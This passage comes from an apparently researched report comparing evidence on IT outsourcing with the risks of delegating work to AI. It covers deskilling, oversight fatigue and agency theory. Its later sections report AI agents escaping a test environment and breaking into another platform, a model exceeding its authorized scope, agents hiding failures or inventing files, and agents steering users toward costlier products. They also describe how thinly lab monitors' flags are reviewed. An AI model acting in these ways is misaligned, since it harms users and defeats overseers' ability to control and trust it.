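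These cases are well known partly because they were dramatic. If 95 out of 100 contracts run without trouble and five collapse, writers will mostly study the five. Case histories can show how trouble develops, but estimating how common it is requires larger samples.

### Success rates

The best-known figures come from a long series of interviews about computing contracts. *The Value of Selective IT Sourcing*, from 1996, covered 62 sourcing decisions at 40 organizations. Its researchers interviewed senior executives, heads of IT, consultants and suppliers' account managers. They compared total outsourcing with *selective sourcing*, in which an organization outsources part of a function and keeps 20 to 80 percent of the budget in-house. They also looked at organizations that had considered suppliers but kept nearly everything in-house.

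Total IT outsourcing did badly. *The Value of Selective IT Sourcing* counted only two such decisions as successes, though seven others were too recent to judge. Willcocks, Lacity and Cullen (2007), in *Information Technology Sourcing Research*, reported success rates through 1995 of 85 percent for selective sourcing and 67 percent for keeping the work in-house.

Lacity and Willcocks (2000), in *Global Information Technology Outsourcing*, extended the collection to 116 decisions at 76 organizations, based on interviews with 271 people. They list what each organization expected and whether it got it. Fourteen decisions were too recent or too poorly documented to judge. The other 102 had the following success rates under different definitions of success.

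| What counts as success | Total outsourcing (29 decisions) | Selective sourcing (56) | In-house (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met expectations | 11 (38%) | 43 (77%) | 13 (76%) |
| Met expectations at least partly | 19 (66%) | 45 (80%) | 13 (76%) |
| Met expectations, with no service problems noted | 11 (38%) | 39 (70%) | 9 (53%) |

Selective sourcing met expectations more often than total outsourcing, by 39 percentage points under the strictest definition of "met expectations". If mixed results also count, the gap shrinks to 15 points. Keeping the work in-house looks as good as selective sourcing if service quality is ignored. Four of the companies that kept their computing in-house cut costs as planned, but some of their services got worse.

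The 39-point gap is too large to attribute to chance if the decisions were independent, but some were not. One British oil company made five of the successful selective decisions, and a British aviation authority made three of the 11 that failed. Companies also tended to sign total outsourcing contracts for about ten years and selective ones for five or less, so we can't tell from the list whether the scope or the length of a contract mattered more.

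Willcocks and colleagues found that in-house departments succeeded because managers had threatened to outsource them, so the in-house success rate is weak evidence about departments that never faced competition. Some of the bidding contests were also unfair. At one American petroleum company, the IT managers asked for bids only on activities that already ran well, so that suppliers would look unnecessary. Costs and services stayed the same.

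### How the definition moves the rate

Lacity and Willcocks counted the Inland Revenue's 1994 contract with EDS as a success. The Revenue was saving £22 million a year on the services in the original agreement, close to what it had expected. But they also noted that the Revenue expected to pay 60 percent more over the whole contract, because of new technology, new requirements and time pressure. A British aerospace company met its savings target on basic services while its IT budget doubled to more than £200 million in four years. If neither contract is counted as a success, the success rate for total outsourcing falls from 38 to 31 percent.

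These scores are defensible, because a client that orders more work should expect a larger bill, and the supplier may have delivered exactly what it promised. But an executive who outsourced to control spending would probably judge the result differently, and auditors who examined the tax authority's later contract worried mainly about the price of the extra work.

The scoring also left room for judgment. A British chemicals company expected to save 30 percent on one contract and saved about 20 percent, which counted as a success. An American bank expected to save 15 percent and had saved 8 percent so far, which counted as mixed. A British insurer expected to save at least 20 percent and was saving 30 percent after it renegotiated its contract, but this counted as a failure, presumably because the original terms hadn't worked.

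The success rate also depends on when the decisions were scored. The first 40 organizations on the list appear to be the ones in the 1996 study, and 14 of their decisions were for total outsourcing. By 2000 Lacity and Willcocks scored five of these as successes, five as failures and four as mixed. The number of successes rose from two to five largely because more results were in.

Other researchers have disputed the advantage of selective sourcing. Willcocks and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Rouse and others, which found selective outsourcers no more likely than other clients to save money or gain flexibility. A 2004 study by Lee and others also found no advantage. Lacity and Willcocks also found that shorter contracts saved more, while Lee and his colleagues found the reverse.

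The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Rouse's group found that cost savings were not significantly related to client satisfaction. In Australian surveys, cost savings fell from the most common reason for outsourcing computing in 1994 to the ninth most common in 2001. A researcher who defined success as cost savings throughout that period would have been measuring something clients cared about less and less.

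Researchers also disagree about what counts as outsourcing. Some include only deals in which the client hands staff, equipment or responsibilities to the supplier. But in a 2001 survey of 235 Australian organizations, only 27 percent of respondents had transferred staff. Kodak, the tax authority and General Motors all transferred staff, so they are better guides to large handovers than to ordinary outsourcing.

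Lacity, Khan and colleagues (2010), in *A review of the IT outsourcing empirical literature and future research directions*, judged that academic studies of IT outsourcing had generally been rigorous and relevant. Even so, the results of such studies can be hard to combine. The safest conclusion is that firms that handed over nearly all of their computing department in the 1980s and 1990s ran a higher risk of disappointment than firms that handed over part of it. The exact rates depend too much on how each study scored outcomes to apply to other kinds of work.

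### How often the work came back

Lacity and Willcocks list 97 decisions to outsource. In at least seven cases, the organization later took some or all of the work back, or rebuilt its own team for new work of the same kind. This seven percent is a minimum because many contracts still had years to run.

Some of these reversals saved money. At an American maker of rubber and plastics, IT costs rose to 4 percent of sales under a seven-year contract. The company ended the contract early, and costs fell to 1 percent of sales after the work returned. A British financial company paid £6 million to leave its contract after about two years. An American county's contract ended after a year, and a judge decided to return the work to county staff.

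More often, unhappy clients kept outsourcing but changed the supplier or the terms. A British retailer cancelled its contract after two years and hired another supplier to run its infrastructure. A European bank signed a 25-year contract based on what the researchers called "false notions of partnerships", then reduced its scope and length a year later.

A company may also want work back because the work has become more important, even if the supplier did nothing wrong. Willcocks and colleagues describe a company that outsourced the design and hosting of its website in 1995, when the site was only a marketing tool. Once the company began selling and serving customers online, the contract hindered this work, so the company ended it at considerable cost and brought the website in-house. Advice to keep only core activities would not have helped much in 1995, because few people could have known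 how important a website would become.

Newer figures on reversals are less direct. Only 4 percent of the technology professionals surveyed in 2011 expected their companies to outsource less, and fewer than 1 percent of British cloud customers change provider each year. Both suggest that companies rarely take outsourced work back, though the second measures only how often customers switch providers.

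### Tests of lost expertise

A failed contract may reflect a bad price or a weak supplier, so success rates don't show whether outsourcing damages a client's own skills. Weigelt (2009) tested this more directly in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, which studied banks that were adopting internet banking.

Weigelt distinguished getting a technology from being able to use it well. A bank could buy a working website from a supplier, but it still had to connect the site to its accounts, change how its staff worked and attract customers. She argued that a bank that relied heavily on suppliers would learn less by doing, invest less in its own people and apply less of the practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Using a survey and archival data, she found that banks that relied more on outsourcing performed worse, though the difference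 was smaller for banks with experience in related technology.

Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict this effect of experience. A bank that has already run an electronic service knows what to ask a supplier and can build on what it receives. The finding also suggests that outsourcing a new technology is most dangerous for organizations without experience, which have the most reason to outsource because they need help.

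*Make or buy of IT-enabled innovation* (Mahnke, Overby and Özcan, 2004) makes a related argument about online stockbroking. Charles Schwab followed the rule "buy tools, build applications". It bought some software but kept its technology department and the systems that processed trades. By the end of 2000 it had more than half of the discount brokerage market. Its main competitors moved online later and relied heavily on suppliers such as IBM. Schwab's early start may explain its success just as well as its in-house programming does. But building its own systems let Schwab keep what it learned, whereas a shared supplier might have carried the same lessons to competitors.

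Mahnke and colleagues also argue that outsourcing might help when a new technology replaces an old one, because a company's own experts may have the wrong skills and may resist the change. An outside supplier can bring in skills the company lacks and break its old habits. On this view, a company should outsource less while a technology is improving step by step, because each improvement builds on the last, and more when the old skills stop being useful.

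That advice is hard to reconcile with Weigelt's results, since internet banking was new and banks that relied on suppliers did worse. Both could be right if suppliers help a bank start quickly but not keep improving. A bank might reasonably hire outsiders to build its first website and have its own staff train alongside them. Weigelt's study is stronger evidence for keeping a bank's own people involved than for refusing outside help.

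### Evidence that outsourcing helped

The strongest contrary evidence also comes from banks. In *The Impact of Business Process Outsourcing on Firm Performance*, Fritsch, Hackethal and colleagues studied 254 German banks between 1994 and 2005. Ninety-nine had outsourced their domestic payments, the settlement of securities trades, or both. The researchers asked managers when the outsourcing happened, then compared these banks' published accounts for the next three years with those of other banks.

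At the banks that outsourced, profit as a share of assets rose by 0.06 percentage points from 0.19 percent, an increase of about a third, while it fell at the other banks. Costs at the banks that outsourced also fell relative to income, though the evidence for this was weaker in the simplest comparison.

Income per euro of personnel costs rose, with no detectable change in personnel spending relative to the bank's size, so the gain didn't come from cutting staff. Fritsch and colleagues think that employees who no longer processed payments spent more time selling to customers, or that suppliers' systems let banks offer more complicated products. They had no direct evidence for either explanation.

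Payments and securities settlement were already standardized. A customer would hardly notice which company processed a transfer, and the bank could easily tell if the money failed to arrive. Setting up a new internet bank was much more open-ended. The German study and Weigelt's are compatible because banks can benefit from outsourcing standardized routines and still be harmed by outsourcing something they need to learn.

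An older study had similar results. According to Fritsch and colleagues' review, Gilley and Rasheed surveyed 94 manufacturers in 2000 and found no overall effect of outsourcing on performance. But outsourcing was associated with better performance in stable markets and worse performance in fast-changing ones.

The German results also showed that banks that spent more days monitoring their suppliers, relative to their size, gained more in cost efficiency but less in profitability. Fritsch and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in profitability to using staff to watch the supplier when they could otherwise have been earning money. Another possible explanation is that banks monitored most closely when a contract was going badly. Banks with individually negotiated contracts did better on both measures, while owning a share of the supplier made no difference.

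Mani, Barua and Whinston argued in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Information Capabilities Design* that clients and suppliers need to exchange little information when a task is simple and separate, but a great deal when it is complicated or tied to the rest of the business. The search engine AltaVista outsourced its email support with a clear contract, training materials on the web and some monitoring by telephone, and cut the department's costs by nearly 40 percent. Procter & Gamble outsourced its payments to suppliers but kept purchasing and finance. These jobs depend on one another, so its staff and the supplier's worked as one team.

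To test the idea, they asked executives responsible for 127 outsourcing relationships how satisfied they were with the supplier's reliability, responsiveness, systems and innovation. Executives were more satisfied when the amount of contact suited the task. Too little contact left the two sides unable to coordinate, while too much took up time and raised expectations that a routine service could not meet.

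This is useful for designing a contract but is weaker evidence about expertise, because the people who managed the relationships also rated them. A client that has forgotten how to do the work may be content with a mediocre supplier. The tax authority's managers had a reliable service and a good relationship with Capgemini for years before auditors criticized what they were paying.

Peukert's *External technology supply and client-side innovation* (2011) used a measure that depends less on managers' satisfaction. It compared how much IT 1,582 German firms outsourced in 2003 with whether they introduced new products or processes between 2004 and 2006. Firms that outsourced more were more likely to introduce new processes. The likelihood of introducing new products rose with outsourcing up to a moderate level, then fell.

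The raw figures show the same hump. Under one way of counting partly outsourced services, 58 percent of firms that outsourced little or nothing introduced a new product, compared with 64 percent of light outsourcers, 43 percent of moderate ones and 49 percent of the heaviest. This seems to support selective sourcing.

But Peukert multiplied each firm's share of outsourced IT by the share of its workplaces with computers, so a firm could score higher just by using more computers. In the lowest group, 39 percent of workplaces had computers, compared with 97 percent in the highest. Firms that use more technology may innovate more regardless of who runs it, and his model did not adjust separately for technology use. His paper, which he labelled preliminary, is therefore only modest evidence that outsourcing itself helped firms innovate.

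Other studies in Fritsch and colleagues' review had mixed results. Among 51 large American companies, costs improved in the year after outsourcing, but profits did not. An older study of 466 American manufacturers found that the benefits of keeping more stages of production inside the firm outweighed the costs. Australian managers reported that outsourcing had reduced their labour costs, but managers who had cut staff in other ways reported similar savings.

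The choice of measure can even reverse the result. A study of German manufacturers found that buying more services was associated with higher returns per employee but lower returns on sales. For example, a firm with 100 employees and a profit of €10 million makes €100,000 per employee. If it outsources 20 jobs and its profit falls to €9 million, its profit per employee rises to €112,500 because only 80 employees remain.

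### Weaker firms outsource more

All these comparisons face a *selection problem*, which arises when the firms that choose to outsource already differ from those that don't. Fritsch and colleagues review several studies in which companies that outsourced their computing had less cash, more debt, slower growth or poorer cost control beforehand. The German banks that outsourced had also been less profitable than the others before outsourcing. Among the German firms Peukert studied, the 47 heaviest outsourcers were much smaller than those that kept their IT in-house, and 55 percent of them described their business conditions as good, compared with about two thirds of the rest.

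This can make outsourcing look harmful when it has no effect. Suppose 100 weak banks earn 0.15 percent on their assets and 100 healthy ones earn 0.25 percent, whether or not they outsource. If 60 of the weak banks outsource but only 20 of the healthy ones do, the outsourcers earn 0.175 percent on average and the others about 0.217 percent. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that outsourcing lowers earnings.

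Comparing the same firms before and after they outsource removes that error but can create the opposite one. Companies often outsource after a bad spell, and some would have recovered anyway. If a bank normally earns 0.25 percent, drops to 0.19 percent, outsources and then returns to 0.25 percent, outsourcing appears to have added 0.06 percentage points.

Recovery alone probably doesn't explain the German results. Fritsch and colleagues found that the banks overtook the average three years after outsourcing, whereas a recovery would only have returned them to the average. But a bank that outsources may also have new managers determined to raise profits in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of outsourcing from a wider change in strategy.

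Selection may also account for part of Weigelt's finding. A bank with weak technical staff is more likely to hire a supplier and more likely to struggle online, even if hiring the supplier does no harm. The harm was smaller among experienced banks, which fits her explanation, but those banks might have coped better with any new technology.

The same problem affects the success rates for total outsourcing. Lacity and Willcocks list a transport company that outsourced while it was bankrupt and needed cash, and a metals company that outsourced to avoid paying to overhaul a poor IT department. Both got mixed results. Either might have done no better with a selective contract, so some of the gap in success rates between total and selective outsourcing may reflect the state of the companies that chose them.

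In an earlier study, Fritsch and Wüllenweber found that successful German banks with varied sources of income also outsourced, and concluded that they did so to set themselves apart from competitors. Selection can therefore bias results in different directions, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that outsourcers were weak.

A fairer test would compare similar firms that outsourced at different times for reasons unrelated to their performance. The study of AI-assisted support agents came closer to such a test, because some agents got the assistant later than others. Outsourcing contracts rarely allow this comparison, because companies choose when to sign them, often after something has gone wrong.

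## Whether delegating to AI erodes expertise in the same way

The banks Weigelt studied seem to have learned less about internet banking when suppliers did more of the work. Handing work to AI could have a similar effect, but "eroding expertise" may refer to different kinds of loss. Employees may lose a skill or never learn it. A firm may lose knowledge when people leave, even if everyone who stays is as good as before. Supervisors may become worse at checking the AI's work. Researchers have measured changes in individual skill, but the argument about firms is still mostly theory, and the evidence about supervisors is indirect.

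### Individual skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. Doctors then used the AI in some examinations and not in others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

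The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose a skill they had practiced that much. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, a habit they could perhaps unlearn. They may also have been more rushed, because the total number of examinations rose by about three quarters after the AI was introduced. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had become worse in a way that the AI didn't make up for. We can't tell which from this study, because nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI.

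*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment done for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In it, 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library they didn't know, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been chance.

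This is good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does much of it, but it doesn't show that experienced programmers forget what they know. Participants took the quiz the same day, so it also can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of using the library.

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, sorted 8,589 risk scenarios for AI agents at work and put 21.3 percent of them under the loss of workers' skills and ability to oversee. An AI model wrote about 97 percent of the scenarios. Workers who read a sample found them plausible, but that doesn't show how often the scenarios occur in practice.

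### How a firm could forget

Older business software is fairly good at preserving what a firm knows. If an insurer's program adds 20 percent to the premium of drivers under 25, the rule remains after its author retires, and a colleague can look it up. In *Fading Memories*, Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue that machine learning is a less stable store of knowledge because it learns from past data and becomes less accurate as conditions change, a problem usually called *model drift*.

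Suppose a factory uses a model to inspect metal parts. While the model works well, the inspectors use their own knowledge less, and some forget it or leave. New employees learn less because the model does the inspecting. Then the factory switches to a different alloy, and the model starts rejecting good parts. To repair it, somebody has to identify which of the new parts are faulty, and the firm now has fewer people who can. After the repair, everyone relies on the model again, so the firm has even less expertise when the next repair is needed.

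*The AI knowledge trap*, a summary of the article from Gerlach's university, the University of Passau, also warns that employees who accept an outdated AI model's judgments may come to share its mistakes and then pass them on when they help retrain it. According to the summary, Gerlach and Lange based their theory of how forgetting might happen on earlier research and collected no new data. Researchers could test the theory by measuring whether each repair of the AI model takes longer than the last or needs more outside help. The theory gives less reason for concern about work that rarely changes, since the AI model would seldom need repair.

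Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, is more optimistic about what a firm can keep. Pedota argues that AI gives firms a way to learn that doesn't depend on what their people already know, because it can find patterns in data from a field where the firm has little experience. This challenges Cohen and Levinthal's idea that a firm can be locked out of a field it has neglected.

AI can also store some *tacit knowledge*, which people use but can't fully explain. An experienced production director may know from many small signs that a batch will go wrong. A model trained on the director's past decisions could learn part of that judgment and make it available to colleagues, even after the director leaves.

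But Pedota also concludes that firms still need experts in the work who can notice when a model's answers stop making sense. The technology chief of one firm told him that a company must be careful once it starts to trust an algorithm, because big changes in the business or its surroundings can make the algorithm behave in ways nobody intended. On this view, a firm could learn from AI in an unfamiliar field, but it would need to hire or train an expert in that field before relying on the results.

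Pedota built this theory from 40 interviews at eight small and medium-sized Italian firms that both use AI and sell it. The firms knew the technology well but had an interest in describing it favourably. Pedota didn't measure whether any of them had gained or lost knowledge.

A firm losing knowledge might not notice. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, another theoretical paper, argues that managers see plausible AI output and assume that the ability behind it is still there. Rohde also cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the misjudgment is still a reason not to rely on employees' own impressions of what AI is doing to their work.

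### The claim of an 8 percent annual loss

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts a number on institutional forgetting. The paper is about public institutions that hand decisions to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most mental work. It takes part of its evidence from outsourcing, so the number could easily turn up in arguments about companies. The formula is:

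capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

Capacity here means the ability to challenge and change what the AI recommends. D is the share of decisions that people no longer deliberate over, from 0 to 1. U is 1 if the institution leaves its capacity unused and 0 otherwise.

If we ignore the last term, an institution that delegates everything loses 8 percent of its capacity each year and has about 43 percent left after ten years. But such an institution is presumably not using its capacity, and with the last term included only about 16 percent is left. Sahoo also tries delegation losses of 3 and 15 percent a year, which leave 74 and 20 percent after ten years without the last term.

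The arithmetic is correct, but the 8 percent figure is poorly supported. The closest match is a loss of about 8 percent a year after Britain privatized prison services, which Sahoo attributes to John Donahue's 1989 book on privatization. But Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992, three years after the book was published. Sahoo also cites a 2011 article by Linda Argote and Ella Miron-Spektor for a loss of 5 to 15 percent of operational knowledge "per task cycle" in outsourcing. A cycle might last a week or several years, so this figure can't support a yearly rate unless we know the cycle's length. The figure for the Pentagon's loss of technical skill, 10 to 12 percent a year, comes from a five-page article in *The Nation*, a political magazine.

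Sahoo also confuses monthly and annual rates. According to the paper, people who relied on AI became 10 to 15 percent worse at correcting it each month, but Sahoo treats this as roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. A loss of 10 percent a month would compound to 72 percent in a year. One of the sources for the separate 9 percent term is an article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, an odd source for the claim that unused skills fade.

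Sahoo then checks the theory against the American federal budget, and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, about 86 percent of all federal spending, to $92 billion in 2024. The federal government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was at most about 7 percent of the total. Even correct spending figures would not measure how much federal officials knew.

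The formula also leaves out hiring and training, so capacity can only fall. Sahoo finds that, at every rate tested, capacity eventually falls too low to recover, but any rate above zero would produce this result given enough time. If the formula were right, General Motors could not have rebuilt its IT department. Outsourcing may well cause a steady loss of knowledge in some organizations, but 8 percent is not a usable estimate of that loss.

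### Whether people can still check the work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The better an automatic system works, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is less prepared when the system fails.

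AI agents often ask for permission before they act. Most requests are harmless, so users get into the habit of approving them without reading closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the developer trains the agent on these approvals, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely.

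This position paper presents no new data, and its main claim combines two problems, fatigue and loss of skill. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention after four hours of approvals can take a break, but one who no longer knows how to write the code needs months of practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rest and rotation for fatigue, and regular work without AI to maintain skill. The jet-engine maker called Company C kept its engineers in practice in much the same way.

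Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize. This shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite programmers who say they struggle to stay attentive, and reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but neither shows how many errors reviewers miss.

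A 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that code review has got worse. Output doubled, while the share of changes reverted, meaning undone after being added to the shared code, stayed flat. Programmers usually revert a change because it caused a problem, so if reviewers were letting through many more bad changes, we might expect that share to rise.

But programmers can only revert a bad change if somebody notices it. Imagine a team that makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 40 are faulty. It notices half of the faults and reverts those 20 changes, or 2 percent of the total. With AI it makes 2,000 changes, of which 120 are faulty, and notices only a third of the faults. It now reverts 40 changes, which is still 2 percent, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 20 to 80.

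The revert rate could also hide an improvement, if AI helped find faults that the team had been missing. Programmers often fix a bad change with another change instead of undoing it, which doesn't count as a revert. A security hole may go unnoticed for years. Code that works but duplicates other code, or that nobody on the team understands, may never cause a revert. The rate also measures the work that people and AI produce together, so it can't show what the developers could do alone.

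A company can test its reviewers more directly by planting errors in the agents' work. If it plants 60 and reviewers catch 20, it knows they miss about two thirds of errors of that kind. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching how long reviews take. If an agent's changes get more complicated but reviewers approve them just as quickly, the reviewers have probably stopped reading some of them. Both methods involve watching employees closely, and reviewers who know a manager is timing them can leave the page open longer.

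### Delegation inside AI companies

AI developers have handed an unusually large share of their own skilled work to agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, collects the companies' figures. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

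Anthropic also reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take this to mean that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as whether a system is safe to release. They are more careful later, where they explain that "leads" means Claude does most of a task after a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. People still set the broad research direction and make the main decisions about training and release.

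When Anthropic checks its AI agents for misbehaviour, people read very little of what the agents do. Its automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and staff read about 50 of them. Because the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people read at most about one in a million. The estimate leaves out the output that engineers look at while directing agents in their ordinary work.

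Companies have good reason to cut back on the checking that remains. According to Anthropic, Claude spends about 80 percent of its working sessions waiting for a person. In a ten-hour session, removing the people would therefore save eight hours, while making Claude faster could save at most two.

None of this shows that the companies' researchers have lost skill, since the figures measure how much work they delegate, not what they still know. But one company has reported that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", and OpenAI has warned that people could become unable to oversee research they no longer understand. A better test would be to plant flaws and see whether human reviewers find them, as airport security managers do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors this way, but Pistillo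 and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

Reviewers also have to act on what they see. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Aventis had the same problem in the Ketek trial, over a longer period.

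### Whether AI can teach and document

An AI agent can record every step it takes and explain it to anyone who asks, whereas a supplier's staff may keep what they learn to themselves. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) argues that companies have long stored documents well but made poor use of them, and that AI could serve as a working memory that brings stored knowledge into daily decisions. A new employee could ask why the firm dropped a supplier in 2019 and get an answer from old emails and minutes within seconds.

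Such a record would have helped the companies whose computing suppliers left their changes undocumented. But a record is useful only if it is accurate and somebody can understand it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures or made up files, and they recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. The log may also be too long to read. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the text they produced. Nobody had to read it all because a computer could check the resulting proof, but most business decisions don't come with a proof.

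There is better evidence that AI can teach. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, generally scored 65 percent or more on the quiz, while those who handed over the work mostly scored below 40 percent. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the first group may have been more curious or more able.

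Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support agents has less of that problem. When the AI system broke down, agents who had been using it still resolved problems faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something from its suggestions. The agents had to read each suggestion and decide what to send, whereas the programmers could let the assistant write the code. That could explain why the agents learned from AI and the programmers learned less, though the jobs differed in many other ways.

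A company may be able to influence whether using AI erodes its employees' expertise. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. This gives them practice and shows the company how often they would have been right without help. Employees may not welcome it, since some evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. It also takes up some of the time the company was using AI to save.

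## Where an AI system differs from an outside contractor

A company can lose its own skills whether it hands work to AI or to a contractor. The two differ in other ways, some of which make delegating to AI riskier than outsourcing and some safer.

| How AI differs from a contractor | Riskier or safer? | What limits the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and lawsuits don't deter the system itself | Riskier | They can still deter its developer |
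| It may pursue aims that nobody chose | Riskier | The client can restrict what it has access to |
| It has no staff for the client to hire back | Riskier | Other employers may still have people with the skills |
| Copies of one model share its faults | Riskier | One correction can fix every copy |
| It can produce more work than people can review | Riskier | The client can slow it down |
| It can take over the checking and managing too | Riskier | The client can keep those jobs for people |
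| The client can record its actions and test it in bulk | Safer | The same request can produce different results |
| The client may be able to replace it quickly | Safer | Each replacement needs testing |
| It makes software cheaper to build in-house | Safer | Most of the cost comes later, from running the software |

### Agency theory and its assumptions

Economists usually study delegation with *agency theory*, their account of the principal-agent problem. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the costs of that problem into three parts, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their division to AI. The client pays for *monitoring* the contractor, and the contractor pays for *bonding*, which means restricting itself in advance, for example by giving a guarantee. The *residual loss* is what the client still loses because the contractor makes different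 decisions than the client would have.

A client can pay a contractor for good results, but an AI agent gains nothing from a bonus, so the client has to rely on human review and restrictions built into the agent. Giving the agent more freedom saves on review but increases the residual loss, which is the loss that review and restrictions don't prevent. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, 9,000 of them small, and a person can check each one for $2. Letting the agent pay the small refunds unchecked saves $18,000, but if it gets 3 percent of them wrong, at $25 each, the company loses $6,750. Letting it also pay the next 900 by size unchecked saves only $1,800, and if it gets 3 percent of those wrong, at $250 each, the company loses another $6,750.

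Bonuses fail with AI systems because they work only if the agent wants something the client can offer, as agency theory assumes. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A developer might be able to train an agent to care about its own wealth, but as the philosopher Matthew Oliver pointed out, this would create the same conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve.

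The company that runs the AI does care about money, so the usual theory still applies to it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a supplier that secretly chooses which AI model to use and how much effort to put in, while the client sees only the result. Clients commonly pay by the *token*, a small chunk of text that models process, which gives the supplier little reason to use a better model. Suppose a weak model costs the supplier $1 per task and is right 80 percent of the time, while a strong one costs $4 and is right 95 percent of the time. If the client pays a fixed fee per task, the supplier earns more by using the weak model. If the client pays only for correct answers, the supplier earns more with the strong model once the price per correct answer exceeds $20. The paper found similar thresholds using real pairs of models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. Those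 questions have known answers, though, and a client can pay only for correct answers if it can tell which ones are correct.

Agency theory also usually blames bad behaviour on self-interest. A contractor who pads a bill has an obvious motive, so the client knows what to check. In January 2025 Kolt saw only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursued interests of their own, but they could still act against their users' interests. For example, *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal AI agents that recommend more expensive products to users they infer are wealthy, even when the user has asked them not to. The paper does not assume that the agents intend anything.

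An agent may also exceed its authority while trying to finish a task. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* recounts that other OpenAI agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment that summer and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

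*Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that users care whether an agent did the job and whether it kept to the goals and permissions they gave it. That second standard is useful, but the paper defines it by what users perceive, so an agent that hid a breach could still score well.

Two other assumptions hold less well for a model that a client rents. A contractor's staff may change, but *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that an AI agent itself changes after the client has delegated work to it, so the client may be relying on a different version from the one it tested. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), the classical theories also assume that an organization sets the limits on its own decisions and can revise them. A bank that rents a model can add rules, but it may be unable to remove ones the developer trained into it.

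Vaezi (2026), in *Rethinking Agency Theory*, objects more broadly that the theory assumes agents have free will and can bear responsibility. This matters a great deal for blame, since nobody can hold a program to account, but less for estimating costs, since the refund calculation is the same whether or not the agent has free will. Agency theory is still useful for deciding how much to check an AI system's work and how much authority to give it, but a client should not expect rewards and threats to prevent the problems that those checks and limits miss.

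### Who pays for a mistake

A contractor has a reason to be careful because it knows that if it causes damage, its client can withhold payment, sue or refuse to hire it again. An organization can switch off an AI agent much faster than it can end a contract, but the threat of being switched off won't necessarily make the agent more careful.

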